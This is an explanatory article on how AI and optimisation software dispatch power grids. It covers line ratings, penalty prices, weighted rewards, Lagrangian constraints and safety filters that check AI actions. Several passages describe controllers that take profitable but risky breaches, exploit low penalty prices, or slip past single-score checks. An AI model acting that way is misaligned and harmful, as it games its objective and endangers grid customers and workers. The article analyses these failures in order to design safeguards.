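# How an AI that dispatches a power grid should act when its objectives conflict with physical safety margins

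## How a power grid is dispatched, and what its safety margins are

Dispatch means deciding, minute by minute, how much each generator, battery and flexible load on a power grid produces or consumes. Control rooms have used computers for this for decades. More recently they have added artificial intelligence, which forecasts demand, drafts switching plans and in a few places may carry out part of a plan itself. Designers give each system an objective, such as low cost, high revenue or a quick return of supply after a fault. The grid also has physical limits, and an action that serves the objective can reduce the safety margin, which is the distance between the grid's present state and those limits. How an AI should act when its objective conflicts with these margins depends on what the margins are, who protects them, and how much of the grid AI controls.

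### Balance, frequency and flow

Power lines store almost no electricity, and batteries and reservoirs hold only a small share of what a large grid uses, so generation has to equal consumption plus losses at every moment. Any imbalance changes the kinetic energy of the spinning generators, which slow down if demand is too high and speed up if it is too low. The generators turn in step, so their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current across the grid (60 hertz in North America, 50 in Europe and China). A falling frequency means that the grid as a whole is short of power, but it doesn't show where the shortage is.

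How fast it falls depends on the energy in the rotating machines:

df/dt = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the shortfall, S the total rating of the machines running, and H the number of seconds for which their stored kinetic energy could supply their full output. If a plant producing 1,000 megawatts suddenly disconnects from a 60-hertz grid with 100,000 megawatts of machines running and an H of 4 seconds, frequency starts to fall at 0.075 hertz per second. If nothing responded, it would drop half a hertz in about seven seconds, to roughly the level at which relays in much of North America begin cutting off customers. Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through power electronics and add little of this inertia unless their controls imitate it. In *电力如何被调度* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Economic Information Daily (经济参考报), Long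 Yun of China Southern Power Grid's dispatch centre named the loss of inertia as one reason the grid is getting harder to keep secure.

Current divides among all the paths open to it, with more on the paths of lower impedance, regardless of any contract. For example, three towns, A, B and C, are at the corners of a triangle of identical lines, and a plant at A sells 90 megawatts to customers at B. The direct line carries 60 megawatts, and the route through C, which has twice the impedance, carries the other 30, even though nobody at C is involved in the sale. Changing that split requires changing where power enters and leaves the grid or altering the network itself, for instance by switching a line out.

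### The margins

*Managing Transmission Line Ratings* (2022), from the US federal energy regulator FERC, defines a line's rating as the most power it can transfer, given thermal, voltage and stability limits. The thermal limit exists because current heats the line, making it expand and sag towards the trees, and past some temperature the damage is permanent. Voltage has to stay within a band, often about 5% either side of its nominal value. Voltage below the band stalls motors and can cause the grid to collapse, while voltage above it damages insulation and triggers protective disconnection of equipment. Stability means that generators stay in step after a disturbance. The power sent from one end of a line to the other rises with the angle between the voltages at the two ends only up to 90 degrees, and increasing the angle further reduces the power delivered.

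The remaining margin is reserve, capacity that the grid operator pays to have ready to raise or lower output after a disturbance. Operators commonly hold enough reserve to cover the sudden loss of the largest plant. This applies the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within limits after the loss of any single major component.

Lines can exceed their continuous limit for a while because metal takes time to heat. PJM, which operates the grid in a region stretching from New Jersey to Chicago, uses several ratings, which equipment owners supply using PJM's method. A line can run at its normal rating indefinitely without damage. The long-term and short-term emergency ratings allow temporary overloads, lasting from 15 minutes to 4 hours according to *Understanding PJM Ratings*, an explainer by the software company Simple Thread. The load-dump rating is the highest, and a line should survive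 15 minutes at that level without tripping (disconnecting automatically). If the flow exceeds that rating, operators have 5 minutes to bring it back down by cutting customers off. For some equipment, the short-term and long-term emergency ratings are equal, and the transmission manual of PJM (2026) includes an overload policy for such cases.

Suppose each line in the triangle has a normal rating of 70 megawatts and an emergency rating of 80. With 60 megawatts on the direct line and 30 on the path through C, every line is within its normal rating. But if the direct line fails, all 90 go through C, which exceeds the emergency rating. The N-1 rule therefore caps the sale at 80 megawatts even while every line is working, and a plant at B has to make the other 10. If a megawatt-hour costs $20 at A and $60 at B, this margin costs $400 an hour. If the direct line then failed, the lines through C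 would carry 80 megawatts, 10 above their normal rating, so operators would have to move another 10 megawatts of production to B before the time limit on the emergency rating ran out.

The control room has to compute that 80-megawatt cap, because no meter measures it. It uses a state estimate, which is a picture of the grid built from measurements and network records, and a network twin, which is a computer model that predicts what an action or an outage would do. Both can be wrong, and the data get worse towards the edge of the grid. Southern China had about 87 gigawatts of small-scale solar in September 2026. Zhang Li, a manager at a China Southern subsidiary, told 经济参考报 that the difficulties with such sources include missing status data, uneven measurements and instructions that never arrive.

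Line limits also change with the weather. Cold, windy weather can raise a line's usable capacity by 10% to 40%, according to US Energy Department research cited by the American Public Power Association. PJM now updates the line ratings it uses for dispatch every hour. This frees capacity that fixed ratings left idle, but it also means any controller depends on having a correct rating for the current hour.

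### Who decides, and how fast

Three kinds of organisation share authority over the grid. The grid operator balances supply and demand across the region and keeps the grid within its limits. The utility owns and switches the wires and sends out repair crews. The plant owner runs a generator or battery and offers its output for sale. In the US these are often separate companies. In most of China, the grid companies both own the wires and run the dispatch centres.

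| Time scale | What happens | Who holds authority |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Protection relays detect a fault and open circuit breakers | The utility or plant owner, through settings chosen in advance |
| Seconds | Generators and batteries respond automatically to frequency | The plant owner's equipment acts, under rules that bind the plant |
| Seconds to minutes | A central computer corrects the remaining imbalance | The grid operator; plants follow its signal |
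| About five minutes | Market software issues new output targets | The grid operator, using offers from plant owners |
| Minutes | Operators redirect flows, call up reserve or cut load | The grid operator instructs; the utility or plant owner carries it out |
| Hours to days | Staff schedule plants, reserve and maintenance | The grid operator coordinates; owners propose outages and declare what is available |

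The *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) from NERC, which writes North America's reliability standards, distinguishes the second and third rows by where the control is located. Devices that react to local conditions provide primary response, while a central system provides secondary control, either manually or automatically. EE Power's *Frequency control in a power system* gives response times of 15 to 30 seconds for primary response, 200 seconds for secondary control, and 15 minutes for the further reserve that operators call up on request.

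The actions in the top rows of the table happen too fast for a person to approve each one. People control them by choosing settings in advance, and a learned controller working at that speed would need its limits set in advance too. The actions in the lower rows leave time for a person to review a proposal, though sometimes not much.

The power market covering five southern Chinese provinces moved to formal operation on October 24, 2026, with 290,000 participants. Long Yun told 经济参考报 that the market's results increasingly determine how plants run, while the dispatch centre keeps its basic responsibility for security. Dispatch there is planned to be divided among the main grid, local distribution networks and microgrids. A day ahead, main-grid dispatchers would run a single optimisation that includes the flexibility and safety limits of the two lower levels. Within the day, distribution dispatchers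 would carry out the resulting plan using preset strategies and deal with anything abnormal. If a local network reported a safety margin wrongly, the error would therefore enter the plan for the whole region.

### Five kinds of software

People use "AI" for almost any program in a control room, and the differences matter a good deal for safety.

Forecasting programs predict demand, wind, sunshine, river flow or the state of charge of batteries (how much energy they hold). They only advise, but their output often feeds straight into another program, so a bad forecast can leave a grid short of reserve even when no one has made a bad decision.

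Conventional optimisers compute the cheapest dispatch within the limits. In outline, such a program chooses the output pᵢ of every plant to minimise the total cost Σ cᵢpᵢ while matching output to demand, keeping each line flow under its normal rating, and keeping each flow predicted after a single outage under the emergency rating. Many versions accept a breach at a set penalty price when no solution meets every limit. The program does not learn, but of the five it has the most established power to act, because its results become instructions to plants about every five minutes. Those results are only as sound as the inputs. ERCOT, which manages 90% of Texas's electric load, traced most pricing anomalies in its real-time market to erroneous input data in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), and acknowledged that some could go undetected for more than six months. It does not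 attribute those errors to AI.

Reinforcement-learning controllers learn by trial and error, usually in simulation, to collect as much reward as possible. In the basic form of the method, exceeding a line limit reduces the reward but is not forbidden. *Grid Mind* (Shi and Wang, 2019) presented such a controller for voltage. Researchers later installed a prototype of this type in the control centre of a State Grid company in Jiangsu province, where it exchanged data with the energy management system every five minutes. These controllers can technically act alone, but whoever connects their output to the equipment decides whether they do.

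Battery bidding software decides when to charge, when to sell, and how much capacity to offer as reserve. Some of it uses conventional optimisation and some uses machine learning. It can submit commercial offers without a person reading each one, and the grid operator's optimiser then decides which to accept. The battery physically responds only after that, but the offers affect how much energy it will have left to supply.

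Language-model agents are large language models that call software tools to study or change the grid. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, argue for a strict division of labour in which the model plans and explains, a trusted solver does the arithmetic, and a separate check decides which results reach the operator. They built an agent this way to fix violations of grid limits after an outage. It cut total violations by 52.3% and repaired 17 of 39 cases, which would help an engineer but leave 22 cases to finish. Most such agents only advise, but one with access to switching commands could change the grid directly.

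### What AI does in control rooms in 2026

Grid operators' own documents show AI used widely for forecasting but little for control. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* draws on an international survey, conducted in 2022 and 2023, of 109 participants from 26 countries, including 58 system operators. CIGRE, an association of power engineers, chose five uses to study: renewable forecasting, security assessment, alarm handling, visual inspection and congestion management. It presented them as parts of a human operator's workflow.

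ERCOT had two learned forecasting tools in service in August 2025. One predicts batteries' state of charge and the other the demand of large flexible loads, from two hours ahead in five-minute steps to a week ahead in hourly steps. ERCOT was also developing a detector for price anomalies, but it listed faster real-time security studies and language-model support for operators only as potential uses. More recent US reporting fits this pattern. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities are using AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs. Outputs that are uneven or impossible to audit are holding back wider use, and one expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, July 2026) describes the Energy Department's Genesis Mission,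 through which the US government is still paying to develop real-time help for operators.

China has gone further, at least according to its grid companies and state media. In July 2026, the developer of the hydro, wind and solar base on the Yalong River, which has 10 gigawatts installed, launched a model for forecasting, dispatch and trading. A company official said in Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026) that the model cut the time needed to analyse river inflow and draft an operating plan from one or two hours to about ten minutes. Its technical lead, Zhou Yu, described it more modestly than the headlines that called it a commander. In 新华社's *给千万千瓦级清洁能源基地配上AI“指挥官”* (2026), Zhou said that the model calculates quickly and offers several plans, and that professional staff make the final decision.

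Hangzhou's "AI dispatcher" works the same way. In *迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员*, 张, 张 and 张 (2026) report watching a shift leader type in an overload risk at a 220-kilovolt substation, on the city's 24th hot day in a row, and get back a load map and a plan for moving supply. Dispatchers then issue the orders themselves. The utility credits the system with an 18.2% rise in supply capability, with no method given for the figure. In Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing, a dispatch agent has been in trial operation since February 2026. *雄安有个“电力智能管家”* (李, 2026) reports that each of its instructions must pass a safety check and get a person's confirmation, and that the system logs every step. *AI赋能电力 如何更好守住万家灯火* (卢, 2026) reports that State Grid's Sichuan company uses an independent system to cross-check the core calculations for trading and dispatch.

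Two cities come closer to direct control by AI. *AI智能调度、数字预警 智慧电力“黑科技”赋能电网运行* (央视新闻, 2026) describes an agent in Xiamen that adjusts the local network's configuration in real time, but it also refers to the agent's "assistance" and does not specify who operates the switches. The case is stronger for Shenzhen. *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (科技日报, 2026) reports that a language model joined the grid's self-healing process there in 2026, and that successful automatic restorations on 10-kilovolt equipment now take 1.5 minutes on average. At that speed, a person is unlikely to be reviewing each step. However, utilities ran automatic restoration with fixed logic long before language models existed, so the speed alone does not show that the model chooses which switches to close.

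The same model also filters the 20,000 to 30,000 alarms that reach Shenzhen's distribution dispatchers each day, which may matter as much as its other role. One dispatcher's daily list has shrunk from about 750 signals to fewer than 50. Although the model's role here is formally advisory, a dispatcher cannot react to an alarm that the filter removed, so the model already has some influence over what gets done.

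Examples of AI directly controlling equipment are easier to find outside dispatch. 卢 described a coal unit in Anhui province where AI runs the exhaust-gas cleaning, with up to 99% of the control automatic. A mistake there would mostly affect only that plant.

China's virtual power plants, which pool small resources such as car chargers and air conditioners, could adjust up to 20.4 gigawatts at the end of June 2026, according to official data cited by Xinhua. That figure measures the size of the pool, not how much of it AI controls. At the Chengdu charging station in the same report, drivers can sell power back to the grid for 2 or 3 yuan per kilowatt-hour at peak times. They start the discharge by hand, Lu noted, and AI is to schedule it once the cars join a virtual power plant. There is even less public evidence about large battery fleets. Vendors sell automatic bidding, and ERCOT includes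 battery dispatch and market bidding in a table of possible uses of AI across the industry, but the table doesn't show how many fleets run on a learned controller or who can overrule it.

Zhu Jizhong's group at South China University of Technology has proposed a research framework for expanding AI's role in stages (朱, 2026, *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架*). It would start with specialised agents for demanding tasks, then link several control desks, and finally let a hierarchy of agents carry out dispatch from end to end under human supervision. Industry insiders quoted in 经济参考报's *迎峰度夏迎来“AI调度员” “AI+能源”加速落地应用* (2026) expect "AI assists, people decide" to hold for a long time, and NERC also wants human operators to have the final say.

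### Where objectives and margins collide

Cheaper dispatch tends to push lines closer to their limits. In the triangle, a controller that ignores the possible outage saves $400 an hour, and on almost every day of the year this causes no harm. Its record looks better than that of a controller that plans for the outage, until the direct line fails. Cost and past performance are therefore poor evidence that a controller respects the N-1 rule.

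Selling a battery's stored energy for revenue conflicts with holding that energy as promised reserve. If a battery's owner has sold 50 megawatts of reserve for one hour, the battery must keep 50 megawatt-hours stored, ignoring losses. When the price of energy jumps, selling that energy becomes very attractive, but high prices often mean that the grid is short of power and more likely to need the reserve.

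Restoring power quickly after a fault can endanger people near the damaged line. If software is scored on how long customers go without power, it can improve its score by switching a line back on early. The line may be lying across a road, or a crew may be working on it, and the control room's data may show neither. Automatic schemes guard against this by isolating the damaged section before restoring the rest, which works as long as they have located the damage correctly. When they restore power within a minute and a half, nobody has time to check the location in person first.

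## How a controller weighs cost against physical limits

In the triangle grid, capping the sale from A to B at 80 megawatts cost $400 an hour, or $40 for each megawatt of overload prevented. Whether dispatch software enforces the cap at that cost depends on how its designers wrote the limit into the problem. They can forbid a breach or put a price on it. ERCOT, PJM and MISO (the grid operator for much of the central US) all price breaches in real time, and designers of learning controllers often do something similar.

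### Penalty prices

With absolute limits, the dispatch problem is:

minimise Σ cᵢpᵢ

subject to Σ pᵢ = D, |fₗ| ≤ Fₗ and |fₗₖ| ≤ Eₗ

As before, pᵢ is the output of plant i and cᵢ is its cost per megawatt-hour. D is demand plus losses. fₗ is the flow on line l, and fₗₖ is the predicted flow on that line after outage k. Fₗ and Eₗ are the line's normal and emergency ratings.

When no dispatch satisfies all of these conditions, a solver returns no answer. So designers let each line exceed its limit by some amount sₗ and add a charge for it:

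minimise Σ cᵢpᵢ + Σ πₗsₗ, with |fₗ| ≤ Fₗ + sₗ and sₗ ≥ 0

The charge πₗ for overloading a line is its penalty price, and post-outage limits have penalty prices too. The line's shadow price is the cost of relieving it by one more megawatt. The software keeps moving generation until the shadow price would exceed the penalty price, then accepts the remaining overload.

Suppose a line is 10 megawatts over its limit, and the only way to relieve it is to shift output from a generator that costs $20 per megawatt-hour to one that costs $900. Each megawatt shifted adds $880 an hour and takes 0.2 megawatts off the line, so relief costs 880 / 0.2 = $4,400 an hour per megawatt of overload. Clearing the whole overload means shifting 50 megawatts, at $44,000 an hour. If the penalty price is $2,000 an hour per megawatt of overload, leaving the line overloaded adds only $20,000 an hour to the objective,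 so the optimiser leaves it. At a penalty price of $5,000, the same overload, with the same physical danger, would add $50,000 an hour, so the optimiser removes it.

A draft of PJM's market manual (2023) uses the same arithmetic, dividing the difference between a plant's offer and the system energy price by the plant's effect on the line. *Transmission Constraint Penalty Factors*, a section of PJM's tariff, sets a default penalty price of $2,000 for most limits inside PJM's region. ERCOT's *Methodology for Setting Maximum Shadow Prices for Network and Power Balance Constraints* (2025) lists four generic values for real-time dispatch, and ERCOT's *PRS Report* (2026) repeated them unchanged in July.

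| Limit | Penalty price per megawatt | Would the optimiser buy relief at $4,400? |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT: overload or voltage breach on the grid as it stands | $5,251 | Yes |
| ERCOT: overload predicted after an outage, above 200 kilovolts | $4,500 | Yes |
| ERCOT: the same, 100 to 200 kilovolts | $3,500 | No |
| ERCOT: the same, below 100 kilovolts | $2,800 | No |
| PJM: default for all voltages | $2,000 | No |

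PJM and ERCOT based these figures on the cost of controlling overloads and the effect on electricity prices, not on the damage an overload does. Handlin (2022), a shift supervisor on PJM's dispatch floor, explained in *Transmission Constraint Penalty Factors* that PJM chose $2,000 because operators had historically been able to control most overloads for less. ERCOT worked from plants' offers and from the effect on electricity prices, because in its market the penalty also affects what customers near the line pay. Calling on a $2,000 offer from a plant with only a 2% effect on the line would take a penalty price of $100,000. If the overload still proved impossible to clear, that one limit could add $50,000 per megawatt-hour to the price at a badly placed point on the grid, compared with about $2,626 at a penalty price of $5,251. These are sensible reasons for a market, but a designer who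 copied $2,000 into a learning controller's reward would not be penalizing overloads according to the harm they do.

The software does reach these prices. ERCOT's *NPRR Comments* (2025) list shadow prices of $3,499.99976 at 6:55 on February 19, 2025, which is the $3,500 cap apart from rounding. One line can also appear in the problem several times, once for each outage that would overload it. Each copy adds its own penalty, so the effective price of an overload can be a multiple of the one the Texas utility commission approved. Under a proposal that still needed the commission's approval in July 2026, ERCOT would normally activate only the worst copy.

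When relieving an overloaded line would cost more than the penalty price, the optimiser, which need not be AI, stops trying and ERCOT's operators take over. They can switch lines, start more plants, manually override a plant's dispatch limits, or prepare to cut off customers. An AI controller with the same prices and no human operators to take over would leave the line overloaded.

Training a controller on past prices is also risky. If the optimiser fails to clear the same overload for more than 20 hours in 30 days, ERCOT recalculates the price cap for that limit and may lower it. That makes sense in a market, since a higher price doesn't help when no more relief is available. But a controller trained on those prices could learn that the lines with the most persistent overloads carry the lowest penalties for overloading.

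### Weighted rewards and learned multipliers

A reinforcement-learning controller learns from a score, so its designers have to get safety into the score somehow. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, trained one to reconfigure simulated grids of 36 and 118 nodes by changing how lines connect. The combined objective, which training tries to make as small as possible, is:

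J = J_op + κ·J_safe

J_op measures operating performance, J_safe measures breaches, and the weight κ sets how much a breach counts. At each step, the program computes the fraction of nodes with voltage outside the permitted band and the fraction of lines above their rating, and J_safe is a weighted average of the two over the run. Zhang and colleagues softened the limits this way because an absolute limit shows the learner only whether it met the limit, not how to improve.

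κ works like a penalty price, though a cruder one. In this formula a line 1% over its rating counts as much as a line 50% over. The larger grid has 186 lines, so one dangerously overloaded line raises the overload fraction by about half a percentage point.

Constrained training replaces the fixed weight with a budget. The designers choose the highest acceptable level of breaches, d, and ask for the lowest J_op with J_safe ≤ d. The standard method combines the two as

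L = J_op + λ(J_safe − d)

and alternates between two updates. One adjusts the controller to reduce L. The other adjusts λ, the Lagrange multiplier, by the rule λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_safe − d)), where η is a small step size. If the controller goes over budget, λ rises and breaches become more expensive in the next round. If it stays under, λ falls. Training in effect discovers its own penalty price. Mathematically, λ is the same kind of object as a shadow price, except that a shadow price in the market belongs to one limit in one five-minute interval, while λ belongs to an average over every line and many steps.

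This is easy to get wrong on paper or in code, and a utility that reads only the headline results can miss the mistake. Zhang and colleagues use a variant in which the safety penalty applies only when the predicted cost of breaches exceeds a tolerance. They set the tolerance to 1 but restrict the prediction to values below 1, so, taken literally, the penalty never applies and λ never changes. The controller still beat the alternatives on overloads and voltage in simulation, so either the code differs from the description or something else produced the improvement, perhaps the language model that proposed safer actions during training. The weights also look swapped, since voltage gets 0.9 and overloads 0.1 in training but the reverse in the evaluation score.

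Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) raise two more general difficulties in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*. The multiplier can make training unstable, and the learner gets less information about breaches as they become rarer. Their alternative did well on emergency braking and four other control tasks, none of which involved a power grid.

### Why a good average is not a guarantee

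Suppose an action earns $5,000 and has a 0.1% chance of causing a breach with a $1 million penalty. Its expected value is $5,000 − 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $4,000, so a controller that maximises expected value takes it. If the controller does this 1,000 times a year, its expected net gain is $4 million and its expected number of breaches is one. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one breach in the year is 63%. A battery's owner makes the same calculation when weighing a fine for falling short on reserve against the revenue from selling energy at a high price.

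Raising the penalty above $5 million would stop this particular action, but not one with a tenth of the risk. The calculation also depends heavily on the 0.1% estimate. If the true figure is 1%, the action loses $5,000 on average, but a controller that still uses 0.1% will keep taking it and cause about ten breaches a year. The probabilities of rare failures are the hardest to estimate, because a year of normal operation may contain no examples.

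A cap on the average rate of breaches has a similar flaw. A rule that lets lines exceed their limits 0.1% of the time permits almost nine hours of breaches a year, and all nine hours could fall on the hottest day, on a line whose emergency rating lasts 15 minutes.

Hao and colleagues define a much stronger standard that requires the controller to stay within every limit at every future step with probability 1. This also rules out states that are within limits now but lead to a breach later. No real grid could meet this standard for every conceivable event, because enough simultaneous failures will cause a breach under any dispatch. But a grid operator can aim to meet it for a stated list of events, such as those covered by the N-1 rule.

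### One score or many limits

Combining limits into a single number can allow harmful actions even when nothing is uncertain. Suppose line A is 20 megawatts over its limit, and a proposed action would leave lines A and B each 9 megawatts over. The total overload would fall from 20 to 18, so a check based on the total would allow the action, even though it overloads a line that was within its limit. A check based on the number of overloaded lines would reject this action, but it would allow the reverse, which relieves line B but pushes line A from 9 megawatts over its limit to 20.

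Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *SiLR* that no single-number score avoids the problem. Any such score must either rank the two states or treat them as equal, so a check based on it will allow at least one of the two moves. SiLR is a checking program for language-model agents repairing a grid already outside its limits. It tests each proposed action on a copy of the simulator and allows the action only if no new limit is breached and no existing breach gets materially worse.

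Zhou and colleagues compared several checks on 42,410 unsafe actions, in simulated states where both voltage and line limits were active. The check that tested every limit separately admitted none of these actions. The check that used one summed score admitted 17,200, or 40.6%, and checks that used other single scores admitted up to 53.6%. A check that considered only which limits were broken, and not how badly, admitted the most, at 63.2%.

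The researchers built the test pool entirely from unsafe actions on a small test grid, so the 40.6% doesn't estimate the failure rate in a control room. The zero is also less impressive than it looks, because SiLR is designed to reject actions that add or worsen a breach, and its simulator matched the simulated grid exactly, which a twin of a real network won't. SiLR also lets an existing breach worsen by up to 5% at each step, which could compound to 63% over ten steps. The proof doesn't depend on the test pool, however, and it applies to a market's summed penalties as much as to an AI's reward.

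### Weighted sums, chance constraints and strict priority

A weighted sum, such as the dispatch objective with penalty prices or J_op + κ·J_safe, always produces an answer and is quick to compute. It works best where a small breach does little harm. A constant price per megawatt cannot represent harm that jumps at a threshold, as happens when a line trips and its flow shifts to neighbouring lines.

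A chance constraint limits the probability of a breach instead of charging for it:

P(|fₗ| ≤ Fₗ) ≥ 1 − ε

The controller can no longer accept a larger risk in return for a larger profit. In practice, the constraint sets a margin below the physical limit. If a line's limit is 80 megawatts and the forecast error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 megawatts, then an ε of 0.1% means scheduling no more than 80 − 3.09 × 3 = 70.7 megawatts. But ε applies to each five-minute interval, and a year has about 105,000 of them, so a line run right at that margin all year would still exceed its limit about 105 times. The constraint also doesn't account for the size of a breach, and if extreme errors are more common than the normal distribution implies, the margin is too small.

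Under strict priority, the software first finds the smallest breaches of safety limits that any dispatch can achieve, then chooses the cheapest dispatch that does no worse. ERCOT comes close to this in its day-ahead market, where penalty prices run from $300,000 to $1.05 million for line limits and reach $5 million for an imbalance between supply and demand. These penalties are so much larger than ordinary offers that their main effect is to determine which limit the software relaxes first. It relaxes limits on lower-voltage lines before those on higher-voltage lines, and at the same voltage it allows a predicted overload before an actual one.

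Strict priority can be a bad idea in real time. According to Handlin, when the penalty price is too high for the relief available, the software moves many generators that each have little effect on the line, and the region's balance of supply and demand suffers. PJM sometimes lowers a penalty price for reliability's sake, to leave those generators free to correct the balance. Even a day ahead, strict priority can fail for computational reasons. PJM (2026) cut its day-ahead dispatch penalty from the usual $30,000 to $2,000 for six limits because those limits made valid solutions hard to reach.

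Putting safety before cost also doesn't settle how to compare one safety limit with another. If the software minimises the sum of all breaches, the problem in SiLR's proof returns. It is better to check each critical limit separately and use prices only to choose among the dispatches that pass.

### When a rigid limit does harm

A serious objection to absolute limits is that obeying them can hurt people. In the triangle, losing the direct line puts 80 megawatts on lines with a normal rating of 70 and an emergency rating of 80. Suppose the plant at B needs 20 minutes to raise its output, and the emergency rating lasts longer than that. A controller that treats 70 as absolute can comply immediately only by cutting off 10 megawatts of customer demand, even though the lines could safely carry the extra power until the plant was ready. Under NERC's draft of the operating-limits standard FAC-011-4,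 planned manual load shedding is acceptable only after every other available adjustment has been made.

Rigid safety checks can also stop a grid that has already breached its limits from recovering. Zhou and colleagues tested a check that allowed an action only if it cleared every breach at once. In 120 simulated episodes that needed several steps to fix, the grid never recovered under this check, but it recovered in all 120 under a check that allowed safe partial progress.

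Human operators faced this choice on September 16, 2025, when MISO lost a major 500-kilovolt element and two limits in its southern region were severely violated. Milton (2026) reviewed the event in *IMM Quarterly Report* for the firm that monitors MISO's market. Operators raised the top penalty price on the two limits to $8,000, started 700 megawatts of generation, ran two units in their emergency ranges, and manually redispatched a nuclear unit and three other large ones. Nobody lost supply, and Milton credits the operators' speed. She describes no role for AI. She also found that the manual orders stayed in place long after the line returned, which cost about $800,000, and that better penalty curves would have handled the overloads at lower cost.

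A limit can be too strict because it is out of date. One limit in MISO's north produced $63 million in congestion costs between October 1 and December 1, 2025, when its rating was raised for the winter. Milton estimated that switching to the winter rating earlier would have avoided nearly all of that. But a controller can't tell from the price alone whether a rating is out of date or the line really can't carry more power. The owner needs to supply a better rating, and the controller should keep to the old one until then.

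The objection is right about the normal rating but much weaker against limits in general. The triangle needs two rules, and both can be absolute: flow never exceeds 80 megawatts, and it stays above 70 for no longer than the emergency rating allows. Before a controller uses the emergency rating, it should also have a workable way to bring flow back down to 70, such as a plant at B that can start in time, because the grid is less protected against a second failure until flow comes down.

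Sometimes cutting off customers is the correct action. On May 25, 2025, MISO had about 600 megawatts of customer demand in Louisiana disconnected because flow had exceeded an interconnection reliability operating limit (IROL). MISO defines an IROL as a limit whose breach could lead to instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading outages, and reliability standards require corrective action within 30 minutes. The American Public Power Association reports that MISO called the disconnection a "very last resort". Tolerating the overload to spare those customers would have put far more customers at risk. Neither MISO nor the association reports that AI was involved.

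### Which limits may carry a price

Pricing violations of a limit is reasonable when the harm is local, grows gradually and can be undone, and when someone will take over if the optimiser doesn't fully relieve the violation. Flow between the normal and emergency ratings meets these conditions for as long as the emergency rating allows. So do overloads predicted on lower-voltage lines after an outage, if operators have a plan that would relieve them in time. Without such a plan, pricing the overload is safe only if the outage doesn't happen.

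The controller should not exceed the highest emergency rating, its time limit, or any limit that guards against cascading outages, however much that would reduce costs. It also should not break rules that protect people, such as keeping a line dead while a crew is working on it.

An optimiser may still need a penalty price for exceeding these limits, but it should be high enough that no saving justifies exceeding them. If ERCOT's usual penalty of $5,251 isn't enough to control an IROL, ERCOT calculates a new one by taking the penalty for being short of power, subtracting the lowest permitted offer of a chosen plant, and dividing the result by that plant's effect on the limit. Turning the plant down by one megawatt leaves the grid one megawatt short but helps keep it within the limit, so at this price the software will let the whole system run short of power before it exceeds the IROL.

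The body responsible for grid security should propose the price, and a public regulator should approve it. Plant owners, battery owners and software vendors gain from a low price and bear little of the cost of a blackout. In Texas, the utility commission approves both ERCOT's method and its values. PJM must publish every change to its defaults. PJM's staff can raise a price during the day, and its *Transmission Constraint Penalty Factor Adjustment Guidelines* (2018) suggest adding about 25% to the cost of relief, which would make the price $5,500 in the $4,400 example.

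In a learning controller, κ, λ and the budget d play the role of penalty prices, and the developer will choose them unless a utility insists otherwise. The grid operator should set them before training and require a new round of tests whenever they change. They are also harder to correct quickly. MISO's operators could raise a penalty to $8,000 during an emergency, but κ affects a controller like Zhang and colleagues' only during training, so changing it means training the controller again.

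## Checking each action before it reaches the grid

A grid operator can also put a safety filter between the controller and the equipment. This separate program checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces any that it predicts will breach a limit. Unlike the penalties inside a trained controller, its limits are ordinary settings, so staff can tighten one during a shift. The filter works the same way whether the proposal comes from a reinforcement-learning controller, a language-model agent or a conventional optimiser.

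### From proposal to release

The controller first has to state its proposed action in a fixed format. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a filter for language-model agents that accepts only four commands: change a generator's output, open a line, cut a given fraction of the demand at one node, or do nothing. The filter rejects any command that names equipment that doesn't exist or gives a number outside the allowed range. This catches garbled commands, but a well-formed command to open a heavily loaded line can still cut off part of the grid.

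The filter then applies the command to a network twin that starts from the current state estimate, and the twin computes the flows that would result. The filter checks each flow against its own limit instead of adding the breaches into one score. The release rule is:

release a only if a is well formed and f̂(x, a) ∈ S

Here x is the state estimate, a the proposed action, f̂(x, a) the grid state that the twin predicts, and S the set of states that satisfy every limit. In Rafy's version, a state is in S only if the grid is connected, every line and generator is within its limits, and any cut in demand is within a budget. If the twin can't find a solution, the action fails the check.

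A filter enforces the N-1 rule only if S includes the list of outages, and Rafy's filter has no such list. Suppose a controller on the triangle grid tries to raise the sale from A to B from 80 to 90 megawatts. Every line would stay within its normal rating, so a filter that checks only the intact grid would release the action. A filter that also simulates the loss of the direct line would find an overload on the path through C and block the action.

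After blocking an action, the filter can look for the nearest safe one:

P(x, ã) = argmin ‖a − ã‖ over all a ∈ A(x), where A(x) = {a : f̂(x, a) ∈ S}

The controller's proposal is ã, and A(x) is the set of actions that pass the check in the current state. For quantities such as megawatts, an action's distance from ã is usually the squared difference. For switching actions, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) counts the controls that differ from the proposal. In the triangle, the safe sale nearest to 90 megawatts is 80 megawatts.

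The nearest safe command is exactly on the limit. If the controller keeps proposing commands beyond the limit, the filter will hold the grid there, with no margin for errors in the digital twin. The nearest safe command may also fail to achieve what the original was meant to do. For example, if the controller proposes closing one line and opening another, the filter might only close the first line, which is safe but may not relieve any strain on the grid.

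### Looking further than one step

An action can pass this check and still lead to a state where no available action keeps the grid within its limits. Suppose a battery is discharging 10 megawatts to keep a line within its limit and has 5 megawatt-hours left, enough for 30 minutes. A filter that looks five minutes ahead will approve the discharge six times. By then the battery is empty, and a plant that could replace it needs 20 minutes to start.

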